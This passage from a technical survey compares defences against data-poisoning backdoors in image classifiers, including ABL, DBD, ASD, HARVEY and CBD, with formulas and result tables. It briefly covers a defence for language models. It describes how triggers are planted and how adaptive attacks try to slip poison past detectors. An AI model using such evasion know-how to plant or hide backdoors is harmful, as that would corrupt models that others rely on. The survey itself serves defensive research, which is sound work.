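*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) later reported that ABL's isolation step can also pick out clean images when the attack is WaNet or Refool, which uses a trigger that imitates a reflection in glass. Unlearning those images lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 84.1% with WaNet and 82.7% with Refool, compared with more than 93% for undefended models. The ASR was at most 2.2% for both attacks, but Gao and colleagues had searched for ABL's best settings against each one, which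 a defender who doesn't know the attack could not do.

### Learning the features before the labels

Local gradient ascent still trains the network on the false labels. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes DBD, a defence that withholds the labels while the network learns its representations. In the paper's comparison on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, ordinary training produced representations in which the poisoned images formed their own cluster, the pattern that the detectors in the previous section rely on. After training on the same images without labels, each poisoned image lay near clean images of its true class. In the digit example, an altered 1 labelled as a 5 would lie among the 1s.

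DBD has three stages:

1. Remove all the labels and train the body of the network by self-supervised learning, in which the images themselves supply the training signal. Huang and colleagues use SimCLR, which distorts each image in two random ways and trains the network to give both versions similar representations. The distortions damage the trigger, and without labels nothing connects it to the target.
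2. Freeze the body, restore the labels, and train only the final layers on the whole dataset for 10 epochs. A poisoned image with a false label now sits among images with a different label, so its loss tends to stay high. Treat the half of the dataset with the lowest loss as credible.
3. Train the whole network by semi-supervised learning, using the credible images with their labels and the rest without.

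ABL isolates the examples with the lowest loss as suspected poison, whereas DBD isolates those with the highest. In ABL, the network fits the trigger quickly because it can build a feature for it. DBD freezes the body of the network after training it without labels, so the final layers can use only the features already learned, which favour the true class over the attacker's label.

With 5% of the data poisoned, DBD reduced the ASR of BadNets, Blend and WaNet on CIFAR-10 from at least 98% to between 0.39% and 1.73%. Clean accuracy fell from about 94–95% to 91–92%. On an ImageNet subset, the ASR was at most 0.33%, with little change in accuracy. The self-supervised stage was essential, because when Huang and colleagues replaced it with ordinary training, the ASR was at least 98.4% for every attack. Skipping only the last stage gave an ASR of 5–7% and an accuracy of only about 82%, because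 the final layers could not adapt the features to the task.

Huang and colleagues also tested DBD against an adaptive attacker who has the entire clean dataset and can alter the whole image. The attacker trains a self-supervised network and optimises the trigger so that the poisoned images cluster together in that network's representations. The attack success rate was 99.70% against ordinary training and 1.02% against DBD. Huang and colleagues think that a trigger optimised for one network loses its effect when the defender trains another from a different random start.

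Other groups have found DBD less reliable. In tests by Gao and colleagues, also with 5% poisoning for the dirty-label attacks, it reduced the ASR below 1% for five of six attacks on CIFAR-10, but the Dynamic attack still succeeded 100% of the time. They attribute this to the second stage, where training the final layers on all the labels, including false ones, can plant the backdoor in those layers. DBD is also slow, taking 45,850 seconds on CIFAR-10 compared with 3,200 for ABL on the same hardware. Most of the difference came from the self-supervised stage.

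### Splitting the data again and again

Both ABL and DBD select suspect examples early. ABL never revises its isolated set, so a clean image isolated by mistake stays there. Gao and colleagues built ASD (adaptively splitting dataset-based defence) to revise the selection at every epoch. It starts with 10 trusted images per class and treats all the others as unlabelled. As training proceeds, it moves the images with the lowest loss into a clean pool, where it uses their labels, until the pool holds half the dataset.

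Hard clean images, such as an unusual photograph of a truck, stay out of the clean pool because their loss is as high as the poisoned images' loss. To tell the two apart, ASD copies the current model and trains the copy for one epoch on the whole dataset with all its labels. The loss on the poisoned images drops sharply, because networks learn backdoors quickly, while the loss on the hard clean images barely changes. ASD adds the images whose loss fell least to the clean pool and discards the copy. Without this step, accuracy was only about 80%.

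Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, ASD averaged an ASR of 1.1% and an accuracy of 93.3%, compared with 2.1% and 88.7% for ABL and 17.0% and 91.5% for DBD. ASD can fail if even a few of its trusted images are poisoned. With four poisoned images among the hundred, the ASR was 99.9% for Blend and 98.9% for CL, although BadNets and WaNet still failed. A defender without trusted images can initialise the model with 100 ImageNet images instead, which kept the ASR below 4% in tests with four attacks.

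Loss can also serve as the starting point for a search through the representations. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2024), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense*, begin with local gradient ascent and take the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as probably poisoned and the 20% with the highest as probably clean. At each layer they look for channels, groups of neurons that respond to the same feature, that are much more active on the suspected poison than on the clean sample. The measure for channel i is

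$$d_i=\max_{x\in P_p} f_i(x)-(\mu_i+3\sigma_i),$$

where f_i(x) is the channel's activation on example x, P_p is the suspected poison, and μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation over the clean sample. They use the maximum for the poison because a few clean images among the suspects would distort an average. Each training example then gets a score, the sum of its activations in the channels with the largest d_i, and a clustering algorithm splits the scores into two groups. The examples in the low-scoring group join the clean sample, which gives better estimates of μ_i and σ_i for the next round.

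After eight rounds, the method found an average of 99.95% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images across nine attacks and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the clean ones. The attacks included the adaptive patch attack that Qi and colleagues designed to defeat this kind of detector. However, Chen, Wu and Zhou poisoned 2,500 images, or 5% of the dataset, and Qi and colleagues had found that their own attacks already lose much of their stealth at 1,000.

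### An auxiliary model that learns only the backdoor

ASD and DBD rely on a model that has learned the clean task well enough to recognise clean examples. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, argue that recognising clean examples is harder than recognising poisoned ones, because the clean task takes a long time to learn and its difficult examples resemble poisoned ones, whereas the backdoor is a single easy rule. Their defence, HARVEY, therefore trains an auxiliary "reference model" to be as backdoored as possible, uses it to identify and discard the poisoned examples, and trains the main model from scratch on the rest.

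#### The loss that does the splitting

HARVEY needs a number that is low for examples that the reference model has learned and high for the rest, with a natural dividing line in between. For an image x, let p(k|x) be the probability that the model gives to class k. Let q(k|x) be the distribution that the label implies, which is 1 for the labelled class y and 0 for every other class. The usual cross-entropy is

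$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}=-\sum_k q(k|x)\log p(k|x)=-\log p(y|x).$$

It has no upper limit, so any threshold on it is arbitrary. Reverse cross-entropy (RCE) swaps the two distributions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RCE}}=-\sum_k p(k|x)\log q(k|x).$$

Because log 0 is undefined, a small number ε replaces the zeros in q. Write C = −log ε. The term for the labelled class vanishes, since log 1 = 0, and every other class contributes its probability times C. Those probabilities add up to 1 − p(y|x), so

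$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RCE}}=\sum_{k\neq y}p(k|x)\,C=C\,\big(1-p(y|x)\big).$$

The loss ranges from 0, when the model is certain of the label, to C, when it gives the label no probability. HARVEY splits the data at the midpoint, C/2, and treats images with a lower loss as poisoned. Zhao and Wressnegger state that ε = 10⁻⁵, which gives C ≈ 11.51 and a threshold of 5.76, but they print the threshold as 4.6052, the value for ε = 10⁻⁴. The choice of ε does not affect the split, because C/2 always corresponds to p(y|x) = 1/2. With ε = 10⁻⁵, an image whose label gets a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.12 and counts as poisoned, while an image whose label gets 0.01 has a loss of 11.40 and counts as clean.

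DBD and ASD use symmetric cross-entropy, a weighted sum of ordinary and reverse cross-entropy that comes from research on mislabelled data. Zhao and Wressnegger found that the reverse part contributes most to separating poisoned from clean examples, while the ordinary part makes the separation less clear. When they used ordinary cross-entropy in HARVEY with a threshold of 5.0, accuracy against four attacks dropped from about 93% to between 84% and 90%, because the split discarded too many clean images. With reverse cross-entropy, DBD resisted some attacks better, but one attack still had an ASR of 96.8%.

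#### The four stages

HARVEY first trains an ordinary model on all the data for 20 epochs. It marks the half of the examples with the lowest reverse cross-entropy as suspect and the other half as clean, then discards the model. The suspect half is still mostly clean. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, at most 5,000 of its 25,000 images are poisoned. But if it contains nearly all the poisoned images, its poisoning rate is about 20%, double that of the full dataset, and a new model trained on it will learn the backdoor more strongly.

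The second stage starts a new reference model from random weights and repeats the following steps for 20 rounds:

1. Train the reference model on the suspect examples for 10 epochs with local gradient ascent, the loss from ABL, but with a threshold γ of only 0.01. The threshold keeps the model from overfitting to the clean examples among the suspects.
2. Train it for one epoch to raise the loss on the examples marked as clean. This step uses only clean examples that the model currently classifies correctly, with a small weight of 0.01 to keep training stable.
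3. Compute the reverse cross-entropy of every example in the dataset and split the dataset again at C/2.
4. Take the half of the new suspect set with the lowest loss as the training data for the next round. If a class has almost disappeared from it, add low-loss examples until the class has at least 1% of its original number.

Each round makes the reference model better at the backdoor and worse at the clean task, which makes the next split more accurate. In a test with Blend, the split stabilised after about ten rounds. Without the unlearning in step 2, the reference model kept learning from clean images among the suspects, and the final model's accuracy fell to between 81% and 88%.

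The third stage recovers clean images that were wrongly marked as poisoned. By the last round, the reference model has learned so little besides the backdoor that it also gives a low loss to most ordinary images of the target class, so the split puts them in the suspect set. A final model trained without them would be bad at recognising that class. HARVEY therefore passes the suspect set back through the reference model from the first round. That model is already backdoored but retains some of the clean task, so it separates ordinary target-class images from triggered ones. Images with a high loss return to the clean set. A reference model from round nine separated them less well because it was closer to a pure backdoor.

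In the fourth stage, HARVEY trains the main model on the clean set for 100 epochs with ordinary cross-entropy. This training excludes the poisoned examples, so the main model has no backdoor to unlearn.

#### The comparison with ABL, DBD and D-ST

Zhao and Wressnegger compared HARVEY with other defences that need no trusted data. One of these, D-ST, relies on poisoned images being more sensitive to transformations than clean ones. It marks a fixed 20% of the data as clean and 5% as poisoned. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard medium-sized network. Each cell shows the ASR followed by the clean accuracy, in per cent. The poisoning rate was 10%, except for CL, which poisoned half of the target class.

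| Attack | No defence | ABL | DBD | D-ST | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 / 93.8 | 0.4 / 90.7 | 14.7 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 92.3 | 0.6 / 93.3 |
| Trojan | 100 / 93.6 | 1.2 / 91.6 | 100 / 93.3 | 0.2 / 94.0 | 0.9 / 94.0 |
| Blend | 100 / 94.0 | 6.6 / 87.7 | 99.9 / 90.3 | 55.5 / 89.9 | 0.6 / 93.4 |
| CL | 100 / 94.3 | 0.8 / 79.4 | 100 / 93.0 | 0.3 / 92.0 | 0.5 / 93.5 |
| Dynamic | 100 / 93.6 | 6.3 / 93.3 | 83.2 / 87.9 | 22.0 / 93.6 | 0.8 / 93.1 |
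| WaNet | 99.9 / 93.4 | 55.8 / 88.7 | 15.3 / 93.0 | 99.7 / 93.1 | 1.2 / 93.6 |
| Average | 100 / 93.8 | 11.9 / 88.6 | 68.8 / 91.8 | 29.6 / 92.5 | 0.8 / 93.5 |

The last row averages the six rows above it. Zhao and Wressnegger report somewhat different averages (an ASR of 73.0% for DBD, for example), but the ranking is the same. HARVEY is the only method in the table that stopped every attack, and on average its accuracy stayed within a few tenths of a point of the undefended models'.

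HARVEY led the other defences by as much on WideResNet-16-1, the smaller network that Li and colleagues had used for ABL. D-ST left an average ASR of 82.9%, and DBD's accuracy fell to 69.3%, because a small network struggles to learn the clean task well enough to recognise clean examples. HARVEY's average ASR was 1.2% with 88.9% accuracy, which fits the claim that a reference model for the backdoor needs little capacity. On Tiny-ImageNet, HARVEY's average ASR was 0.11%, and its accuracy matched that of undefended training. DBD failed against all six backdoors, while ABL removed five. Under ABL, Blend kept an ASR of 99.99%, and accuracy fell by about ten points.

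The figures for DBD are much worse than those its developers, Huang and colleagues, published. They reported an ASR of 1.73% for Blend with 5% of the data poisoned, and they say that the method still worked at 20%. Gao and colleagues also found that DBD stops Blend on CIFAR-10. Part of the difference may come from the poisoning rate and the strength of the attacks, since Huang and colleagues poisoned only a quarter of the target class in their clean-label tests. The difference also shows how much a defence's score can depend on who runs it. The people who ran this comparison had developed the winning method, although they did give ABL an advantage by choosing the threshold γ that worked best against each attack.

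Zhao and Wressnegger also counted the poisoned images that each method caught on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Recall is the share of poisoned images that the method puts in the suspect set, and precision is the share of the suspect set that is poisoned.

| Method | Average recall | Average precision | Poison left in the clean set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBD | 60.2% | 12.1% | 7.95% |
| D-ST | 85.2% | 40.1% | 1.69% |
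| HARVEY | 99.7% | 66.0% | 0.03% |

HARVEY finds almost all the poisoned images, but about a third of the images it discards are clean. With 5,000 poisoned images, a precision of 66% means discarding about 7,600 images, of which some 2,600 are clean. Those are about 6% of the clean images in CIFAR-10, which explains why the loss of accuracy is small. Losing the same proportion could do more harm in a dataset where some classes have few examples. DBD's precision is low partly because it always treats half of the data as suspect, and with 10% poisoning no more than a fifth of that half can be poisoned. Low precision harms DBD less than it would harm HARVEY, because DBD keeps the suspect images and drops only their labels.

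HARVEY caught every poisoned image from BadNets, Blend and Dynamic. It did worst against WaNet, where it caught 98.5% and left about 70 in the training set, too few for the attack to work (the attack success rate was 1.2%). When the data contained no poison, HARVEY still removed some images, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 fell only from 93.87% to 93.79%. On the smaller network it fell by about one percentage point.

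#### Cost, settings and an adaptive attack

The table gives the training time in hours on one graphics card, as Zhao and Wressnegger measured it.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | ABL | DBD | D-ST | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 19.25 | 1.76 | 0.95 |
| GTSRB | 0.42 | 0.55 | 16.21 | 1.43 | 0.74 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 3.19 | 3.48 | 114.13 | 10.59 | 5.68 |

HARVEY takes a little under twice as long as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the 20 rounds with the reference model take about as long as the final training run, which is slightly faster than ordinary training because it uses less data. Using the suspect images without labels in the final run, as DBD does, lowered the ASR a little further but made that run six times slower.

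HARVEY has several settings that the defender must choose without knowing the attack. It worked well with γ below 0.015. At 0.02, the reference model learned the varied triggers of Dynamic and WaNet less well, and the unlearning step then made the split worse, especially for Dynamic. An unlearning weight of 0.015 or more either lowered accuracy or worsened the split. With the default settings, HARVEY kept the ASR at or below 2.15% on three other network architectures, and it worked for all ten CIFAR-10 target classes. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the backdoors still failed, but accuracy fell to 90–92%.

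Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY against an informed attacker who can alter the dataset but not the training. The attacker replaces part of the clean data with many copies of one clean photograph of an aeroplane. A network learns the repeated image as quickly as it learns a trigger, so the copies might fill the suspect set and leave the real poison in the clean set. The researchers ran this attack with each of the six backdoors, once with aeroplanes as the target class and once with cars.

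The decoy made the split somewhat worse. With aeroplanes as the target, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 53–66%, compared with 72–85% in the ordinary tests. Accuracy fell to 88–92% across the two versions, partly because the copies had replaced real images. The backdoors still failed, and the highest ASR was 2.57%, for WaNet. HARVEY looks for anything a network learns quickly, so it can flag the decoy and the poison together.

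A decoy adds a second pattern that the model learns quickly, but the backdoor remains as easy to learn as before. An attacker could instead try to make the backdoor slower to learn, for example by leaving correct labels on some triggered images, as Qi and colleagues did to evade detectors. HARVEY depends on most of the poison being in the low-loss half after the first 20 epochs, and it was not tested against this kind of attack. Li and colleagues had raised the same possibility for ABL, that an attacker might force the loss on poisoned examples to stay high, but they knew of no way to do so without controlling the training procedure.

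## Training the main model to be independent of a backdoored one

HARVEY uses a backdoored auxiliary model to pick out images to discard. *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD), which also uses a backdoored auxiliary model but keeps every image in the training set. CBD trains the main model so that its representations share as little information as possible with the auxiliary model's.

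### The attack as a common cause of image and label

Zhang and colleagues start from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. Its variables are the image X, the label Y and the attack B, which is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one. An arrow runs from X to Y because what an image shows determines its label. Arrows also run from B to X and from B to Y, because the attacker adds the trigger to the image and sets the label to the target. This makes B a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables occur together even if neither affects the other. In the digit example, the bright pixel and the label 5 occur together because the attacker added the pixel and set the label, not because the pixel turns the image into a 5.

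The graph fits dirty-label attacks best. In a clean-label attack, the label determines which images the attacker poisons, so the arrow between B and Y should point the other way, though the trigger and the target still occur together in the data.

Statisticians happen to call a route like X ← B → Y a "backdoor path", which *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* (2022) defines as a non-causal path between X and Y with an arrow into X. The textbook way to remove its influence is the backdoor adjustment:

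$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_{b\in\{0,1\}}P(Y\mid X,B=b)\,P(B=b).$$

Here do(X) means that somebody sets X to a value instead of observing it. Suppose a training set has 1,000 digits, and 100 of them are poisoned with a bright pixel and the label 5. Ten clean images also have a bright pixel by accident, and one of those is a real 5. Of the 110 images with the pixel, 101 (92%) have the label 5, and ordinary training picks up this association. The formula takes the fraction of images with the pixel that are labelled 5, separately for clean and poisoned images, and weights each fraction by that group's share of the whole dataset, which gives 0.1 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.19.

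The calculation requires the value of B for every image, which the defender doesn't have. A defender who had those values could delete the 100 poisoned images instead.

Causal inference also offers the front-door adjustment, which works when the confounder cannot be observed. It needs a mediator, a variable that carries the whole effect of X on Y and that the confounder does not influence directly. The analyst combines the estimated effect of X on the mediator with that of the mediator on Y. In *Causality Based Front-door Defense Against Backdoor Attack on Language Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) use a rewritten version of the input text as the mediator. They fine-tuned an additional language model to rewrite the input while keeping its meaning. Against triggers made of words, sentences and grammatical constructions, this lowered the ASR from 93.63% to 15.12%, while the best earlier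 defence left it at 66.61%. The rewriting adds computation, and *Enhancing Front-door Defense with Causal Effect Maximization in Large Language Models* lists heavy computation as a drawback of existing defences of this kind.

Zhang and colleagues assume that a network's hidden representations reflect both the real causes of the label and the attacker's influence. CBD tries to separate the two within those representations and does not calculate either adjustment. The graph motivates this step but doesn't guarantee that the separation succeeds, so the evidence for CBD comes from its experiments.

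### What the two models learn

The auxiliary model trains on the whole poisoned dataset with ordinary cross-entropy for about five epochs, and then its weights are frozen. By that point its loss on poisoned images is almost zero, but it is still far from converged on the clean ones. CBD depends on the model learning poisoned images faster than clean ones, which Li and colleagues also used for ABL. Only early stopping keeps the auxiliary model from learning the real task as well.

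The main model then trains on the same data for 100 epochs. For each image, the last hidden layer of the auxiliary model gives a representation r, and that of the main model gives a representation z. Both are vectors of 64 numbers. With capital letters for the corresponding random variables, the ideal loss for the main model would be

$$\mathcal{L}=\beta\, I(Z;X)-I(Z;Y)+I(Z;R).$$

I(Z;R) is the mutual information between Z and R, which measures how much knowing one of them reveals about the other:

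$$I(Z;R)=\sum_{z,r}p(z,r)\log\frac{p(z,r)}{p(z)\,p(r)}.$$

If Z and R were two fair coins tossed separately, each of the four possible outcomes would have probability 1/4. This equals 1/2 × 1/2, so every logarithm would be zero, and so would the mutual information. If the coins always matched, each of the two possible outcomes would have probability 1/2, and the mutual information would be log 2, or one bit.

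The ideal loss therefore rewards a representation that says a lot about the label, and penalises one that carries other details of the image or overlaps with the auxiliary model's. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a neural network, so Zhang and colleagues replace them with three terms that they can compute:

$$\mathcal{L}_C=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{wce}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}+\beta\lVert z\rVert_2^2.$$

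**The norm penalty.** The term β‖z‖² stands in for I(Z;X). If the representation of an image were a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variances σ_d², the mutual information could not exceed the average over all images of

$$\tfrac12\lVert\mu(x)\rVert_2^2+\tfrac12\sum_d\big(\sigma_d^2-\log\sigma_d^2-1\big).$$

CBD fixes the variances at zero, so z equals μ(x) and training can lower only the first part, the squared length of μ(x). The bound is infinite at zero variance, so the term is best understood as an ordinary penalty on large representations. Its weight β is small, between 0.00001 and 0.001.

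**The adversarial term.** To lower I(Z;R), CBD trains a third, very small network, the discriminator D, alongside the main model. Its input is a pair of representations. In a true pair, z and r come from the same image. In a shuffled pair, r comes from a different image in the batch, so the two have nothing to do with each other. The discriminator learns to give true pairs higher scores than shuffled ones, and the main model learns to make the difference as small as possible:

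$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}=\min_{\theta_C}\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{p(z,r)}[D_\phi(z,r)]-\mathbb{E}_{p(z)p(r)}[D_\phi(z,r)].$$

If both models represent the trigger, the true pair for a poisoned image contains it in both halves, while a shuffled pair often contains it in only one. The discriminator can use this to tell the pairs apart, and the main model can prevent that by removing the trigger from z. With a perfect discriminator, the score difference would be zero exactly when z and r are independent, though it is not the mutual information itself. CBD's discriminator has only two layers and could miss a complicated dependence.

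**The weighted cross-entropy.** The last part, L_wce, trains the main model on the labels, but each example counts according to the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{CE_B}{CE_B+CE_C},$$

where CE_B and CE_C are the auxiliary and main models' losses on that example. Consider a poisoned image early in training, with a loss of 0.05 on the auxiliary model and 1.5 on the main model. Its weight is 0.05/1.55, or about 0.03. A clean image with losses of 1.8 and 1.2 gets a weight of 1.8/3.0 = 0.6, almost 19 times as much.

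The weighting is unlikely to be enough on its own. If 5,000 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 are poisoned and these weights are typical, the poison accounts for about 0.6% of the total weight, and many common attacks work with no more than that. The weights also change during training. If the main model learns to recognise the true class of a poisoned image, its loss on the false label rises, perhaps to 4, and the weight drops to 0.012. But if the model starts to learn the backdoor and its loss falls to 0.05, the weight rises to 0.5. The weighting therefore slows the backdoor at first but weakens as the model learns it, so the adversarial term has to provide much of the defence. Zhang and colleagues report results only for the complete method, so each term's contribution is unknown.

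### Where the weighting comes from

The formula for w comes from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020), which addresses a different problem. The paper is about training classifiers on datasets with misleading patterns, such as digits whose colour nearly always matches their value. Its method trains one network to rely on the easy pattern and uses that network's losses to make a second network concentrate on the images where the pattern fails. When colour matched the digit in 99.5% of the training images, this raised accuracy on a test set without the pattern from 35.34% to 63.39%. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the general approach "be different" supervision.

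Nam and colleagues also found that a misleading pattern does harm only if it is easier to learn than the real task. When the task was to read the digit and colour was the misleading pattern, the network scored 50% on the unbiased test, compared with 96% after training on unbiased data. When the roles were swapped, accuracy stayed at 99.97%, and losses were almost the same for images that followed the pattern and images that broke it, so weights based on those losses contain no useful signal. CBD would therefore find it difficult to separate a backdoor from the real task if the two were about equally hard to learn.

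*Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (2022) showed that methods of this family are also vulnerable to mislabelled training data, which includes dirty-label poisoned images. If the auxiliary model hasn't picked up the trigger on such an image, it predicts the true class, and its loss on the false label is high. With losses of 4 on the auxiliary model and 1.5 on the main one, the image gets a weight of 0.73, more than the clean image above. The main model's training therefore gives extra emphasis to poisoned images that the auxiliary model misses.

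### The developers' results

Zhang and colleagues tested CBD with 10% of the data poisoned, mostly on the small network WideResNet-16-1. Across six attacks, the average ASR was 1.60% on CIFAR-10 and 1.82% on GTSRB. Across four attacks on a subset of ImageNet, it was 0.91%. In the same tests, ABL averaged between 5.9% and 10.3%, and DBD between 2.4% and 4.5%. CBD lowered accuracy only slightly. When the training data contained no poison, accuracy was 88.95% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.14% for ordinary training, and 96.54% on GTSRB, compared with 97.74%.

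CBD kept the ASR low on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates from 1% to 50%. At 1%, the ASR for four attacks was at most 1.13%. At 50%, it ranged from 1.47% (BadNets) to 8.75% (WaNet), although accuracy had dropped to 70–79% for three of the four. CBD added 11–17% to the training time, compared with roughly 360% for DBD. Consistent with the intended mechanism, a plot of the representations showed the BadNets images in a separate cluster in the auxiliary model but close to clean images of their true class in the main model.

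CBD was weakest against WaNet on CIFAR-10, where the ASR was 4.24%, and against SIG on GTSRB, where it was 5.41%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to subtle triggers, which are harder for the auxiliary model to pick up.

They also designed an adaptive attack that aims at this weakness by making the backdoor slow to learn. The attacker has the entire clean dataset and may know the network's architecture, but cannot touch the training. The attacker trains a network of their own and adds noise δ to each poisoned image to keep the loss on it high:

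$$\min_\theta\Big[\sum_{x\in D}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_{x\in D'}\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big],$$

where D is the clean data, D′ is the poisoned data, and ϵ limits the change to 8 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel, which people don't notice. In the attacker's own network the noise did raise the loss on the poisoned images. Against a model without any defence, the ASR was 97–100% for the four attacks that the researchers modified in this way. CBD reduced it to between 2.57% and 5.19%.

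Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the noise loses its effect when someone trains a new network from a different random start. Huang and colleagues offered the same explanation for an adaptive attack on DBD. If it is right, the defender's auxiliary model probably still learned the poisoned images in this test quickly. The test then provides little evidence about how well CBD handles a backdoor that is slow to learn. Zhang and colleagues state that CBD becomes ineffective if the auxiliary model fails to capture the backdoor.

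### A later test with other networks

Zhao and Wressnegger compared CBD with HARVEY. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results beside those from the CBD paper. Each cell gives the ASR, then the clean accuracy, in per cent. A dash means that the researchers did not test that attack.

| Attack | Developers' test, WideResNet-16-1 | Later test, WideResNet-16-1 | Later test, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
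| BadNets | 1.1 / 87.5 | 1.1 / 88.0 | 1.5 / 88.2 |
| Trojan | 1.2 / 87.5 | 1.0 / 87.9 | 1.9 / 91.4 |
| Blend | 2.0 / 87.5 | 85.1 / 80.2 | 5.8 / 86.3 |
| SIG | 0.3 / 87.3 | – | – |
| CL | – | 0.0 / 88.2 | 0.2 / 92.8 |
| Dynamic | 0.9 / 85.7 | 1.0 / 86.1 | 69.1 / 92.4 |
| WaNet | 4.2 / 86.6 | 2.0 / 85.1 | 32.7 / 88.5 |

Zhao and Wressnegger report an average attack success rate (ASR) of 16.41% for CBD with ResNet-18, although the six figures in the last column average 18.5%. With the smaller WideResNet-16-1, the average was 15.04%, almost all of it from Blend. Their results on this network are close to the previously published figures for every attack tested in both studies except Blend, where they measured an ASR of 85.12%, compared with the published 1.96%.

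Whether CBD fails depends on the combination of attack and network. Blend remained effective against it on WideResNet-16-1, and Dynamic did on ResNet-18. The same happened on GTSRB, with an ASR of 97.19% for Blend on the smaller network and 99.36% for Dynamic on the larger one. CBD did much better on Tiny-ImageNet, where the average ASR was 3.29% and the highest was 17.54%, for WaNet, but accuracy fell from 57.0% to 50.9%.

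Slow learning doesn't readily explain these failures, since Li and colleagues found that networks learn both Blend and Dynamic within about two epochs. The attacks may have differed in strength. The Blend trigger in the later test was a cartoon picture at 10% opacity. The method of choosing settings may also matter. Zhao and Wressnegger trained the auxiliary model for 3, 5 and 8 epochs and kept the result with the highest clean accuracy, but a backdoored model can easily have high clean accuracy. This method was less generous than their treatment of ABL, but closer to what a real defender could do.

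Zhang and colleagues chose among the same three values by cross-validation, training on part of the data and measuring accuracy on the rest. This requires no knowledge of the attack, but the held-out images come from the same poisoned dataset. Because the poisoned images are mislabelled, a model that has learned the backdoor can score higher on them than a clean model, so the procedure can favour the setting that defends worse.

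### Real features in the wrong model

Zhang and colleagues concede that the auxiliary model may still learn some real features, and that making the main model independent of it may discard information the main model needs. The first problem can cause the second. If the auxiliary model learns within five epochs that red octagons are stop signs, as well as learning the trigger, the adversarial term penalises the main model for representing red octagons, because the discriminator responds to any overlap. The weighting makes this worse by giving easy, correctly labelled stop signs small weights early in training.

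This problem should be greatest on GTSRB, because road signs are easy to classify. Zhao and Wressnegger found that CBD's average accuracy on GTSRB with ResNet-18 was 79.26%, compared with 97.25% for undefended models, and that it fell to 54.20% under the Trojan attack. They explain that the contrast between a clean and a poisoned model is unclear on such an easy dataset.

Clean data shows the loss of accuracy most directly, because everything the auxiliary model learns from it is legitimate. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with CBD on clean data gave 84.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 91.19% without a defence, and 75.45% against 99.33% on GTSRB with ResNet-18. Several of the paper's CBD figures for poisoned data match Zhang and colleagues' published figures to the second decimal, so those are probably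 not from a new test, but the clean-data figures are different. The accuracy losses on clean data are also far larger than the loss of about one point that CBD's developers reported for clean GTSRB data on the smaller network.

The number of epochs for the auxiliary model therefore involves a trade-off. With too few, it misses part of the backdoor, and with too many, it learns more of the real task. The best number probably differs between attacks. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) measured mutual information during training under six attacks and found that it changed differently depending on the attack.

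The assumption that backdoors are easier to learn may also fail when training starts from an existing model. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tested ABL and CBD for a defender who adapts a pre-trained network, which may itself contain a backdoor, to a new dataset. It found no consistent evidence that backdoor features were easier to learn than clean ones, and concluded that both defences suppress the wrong things.

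### Successors

One way to keep real features out of the auxiliary model is to make it too small to learn many of them. In *Learning from Distinction*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) use a low-capacity model as a "teacher" and adjust the weights of examples during training to guide the "student", the main model, away from the backdoor. They report an ASR of 0.67% on CIFAR-10, 6.14% on GTSRB and 1.42% on an ImageNet subset, with accuracy losses below 1, 3 and 1 per cent respectively. GTSRB, the road-sign dataset, was again the hardest case on both measures, possibly because even a small network learns a good deal about road signs.

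Zhu and colleagues build the auxiliary model into the main network as a small side branch, which they remove after training. They balance the two branches with a ratio much like CBD's, but calculate it from the entropy of each branch's predictions, which is low when a branch is confident. To test whether separating representations is enough, they pushed the two feature vectors apart without directly constraining the branches' predictions. All five backdoors survived on CIFAR-10, with ASRs between 76% and 98%. They explain that the final classifier can adapt to the backdoor even if the features differ. When they also trained the branches to make different predictions, the average ASR fell to 0.48%.

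This result doesn't carry over directly to CBD, because Zhu and colleagues measured separation by the angle between the vectors. Two vectors can be at right angles and still both encode whether the trigger is present. Zero mutual information would rule this out. CBD aims for that stronger condition, but its small discriminator can only check for it approximately.

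## Letting a small component absorb the backdoor

CBD freezes its auxiliary model after about five epochs, so the main model can still learn any part of the backdoor that the auxiliary model missed. Other defences keep training a small auxiliary component alongside the main model. They make the backdoor easy for this component to learn and harder for the rest of the network, then discard the component after training.

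### A classification head that the defender replaces

In *Trap and Replace*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) divide an image classifier into a stem, which contains most of the layers and turns the image into a representation, and a small classification head, which turns the representation into a label. They try to confine the backdoor to the head, because a defender can train a new head on a small set of trusted images.

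Replacing the head of an ordinarily trained network often fails to remove the backdoor, because the stem has learned it too. In the digit example, a backdoored stem may give a 1 with the bright pixel nearly the same representation as a genuine 5. Any head that recognises 5s will then label that 1 a 5, even if the head was trained only on clean images.

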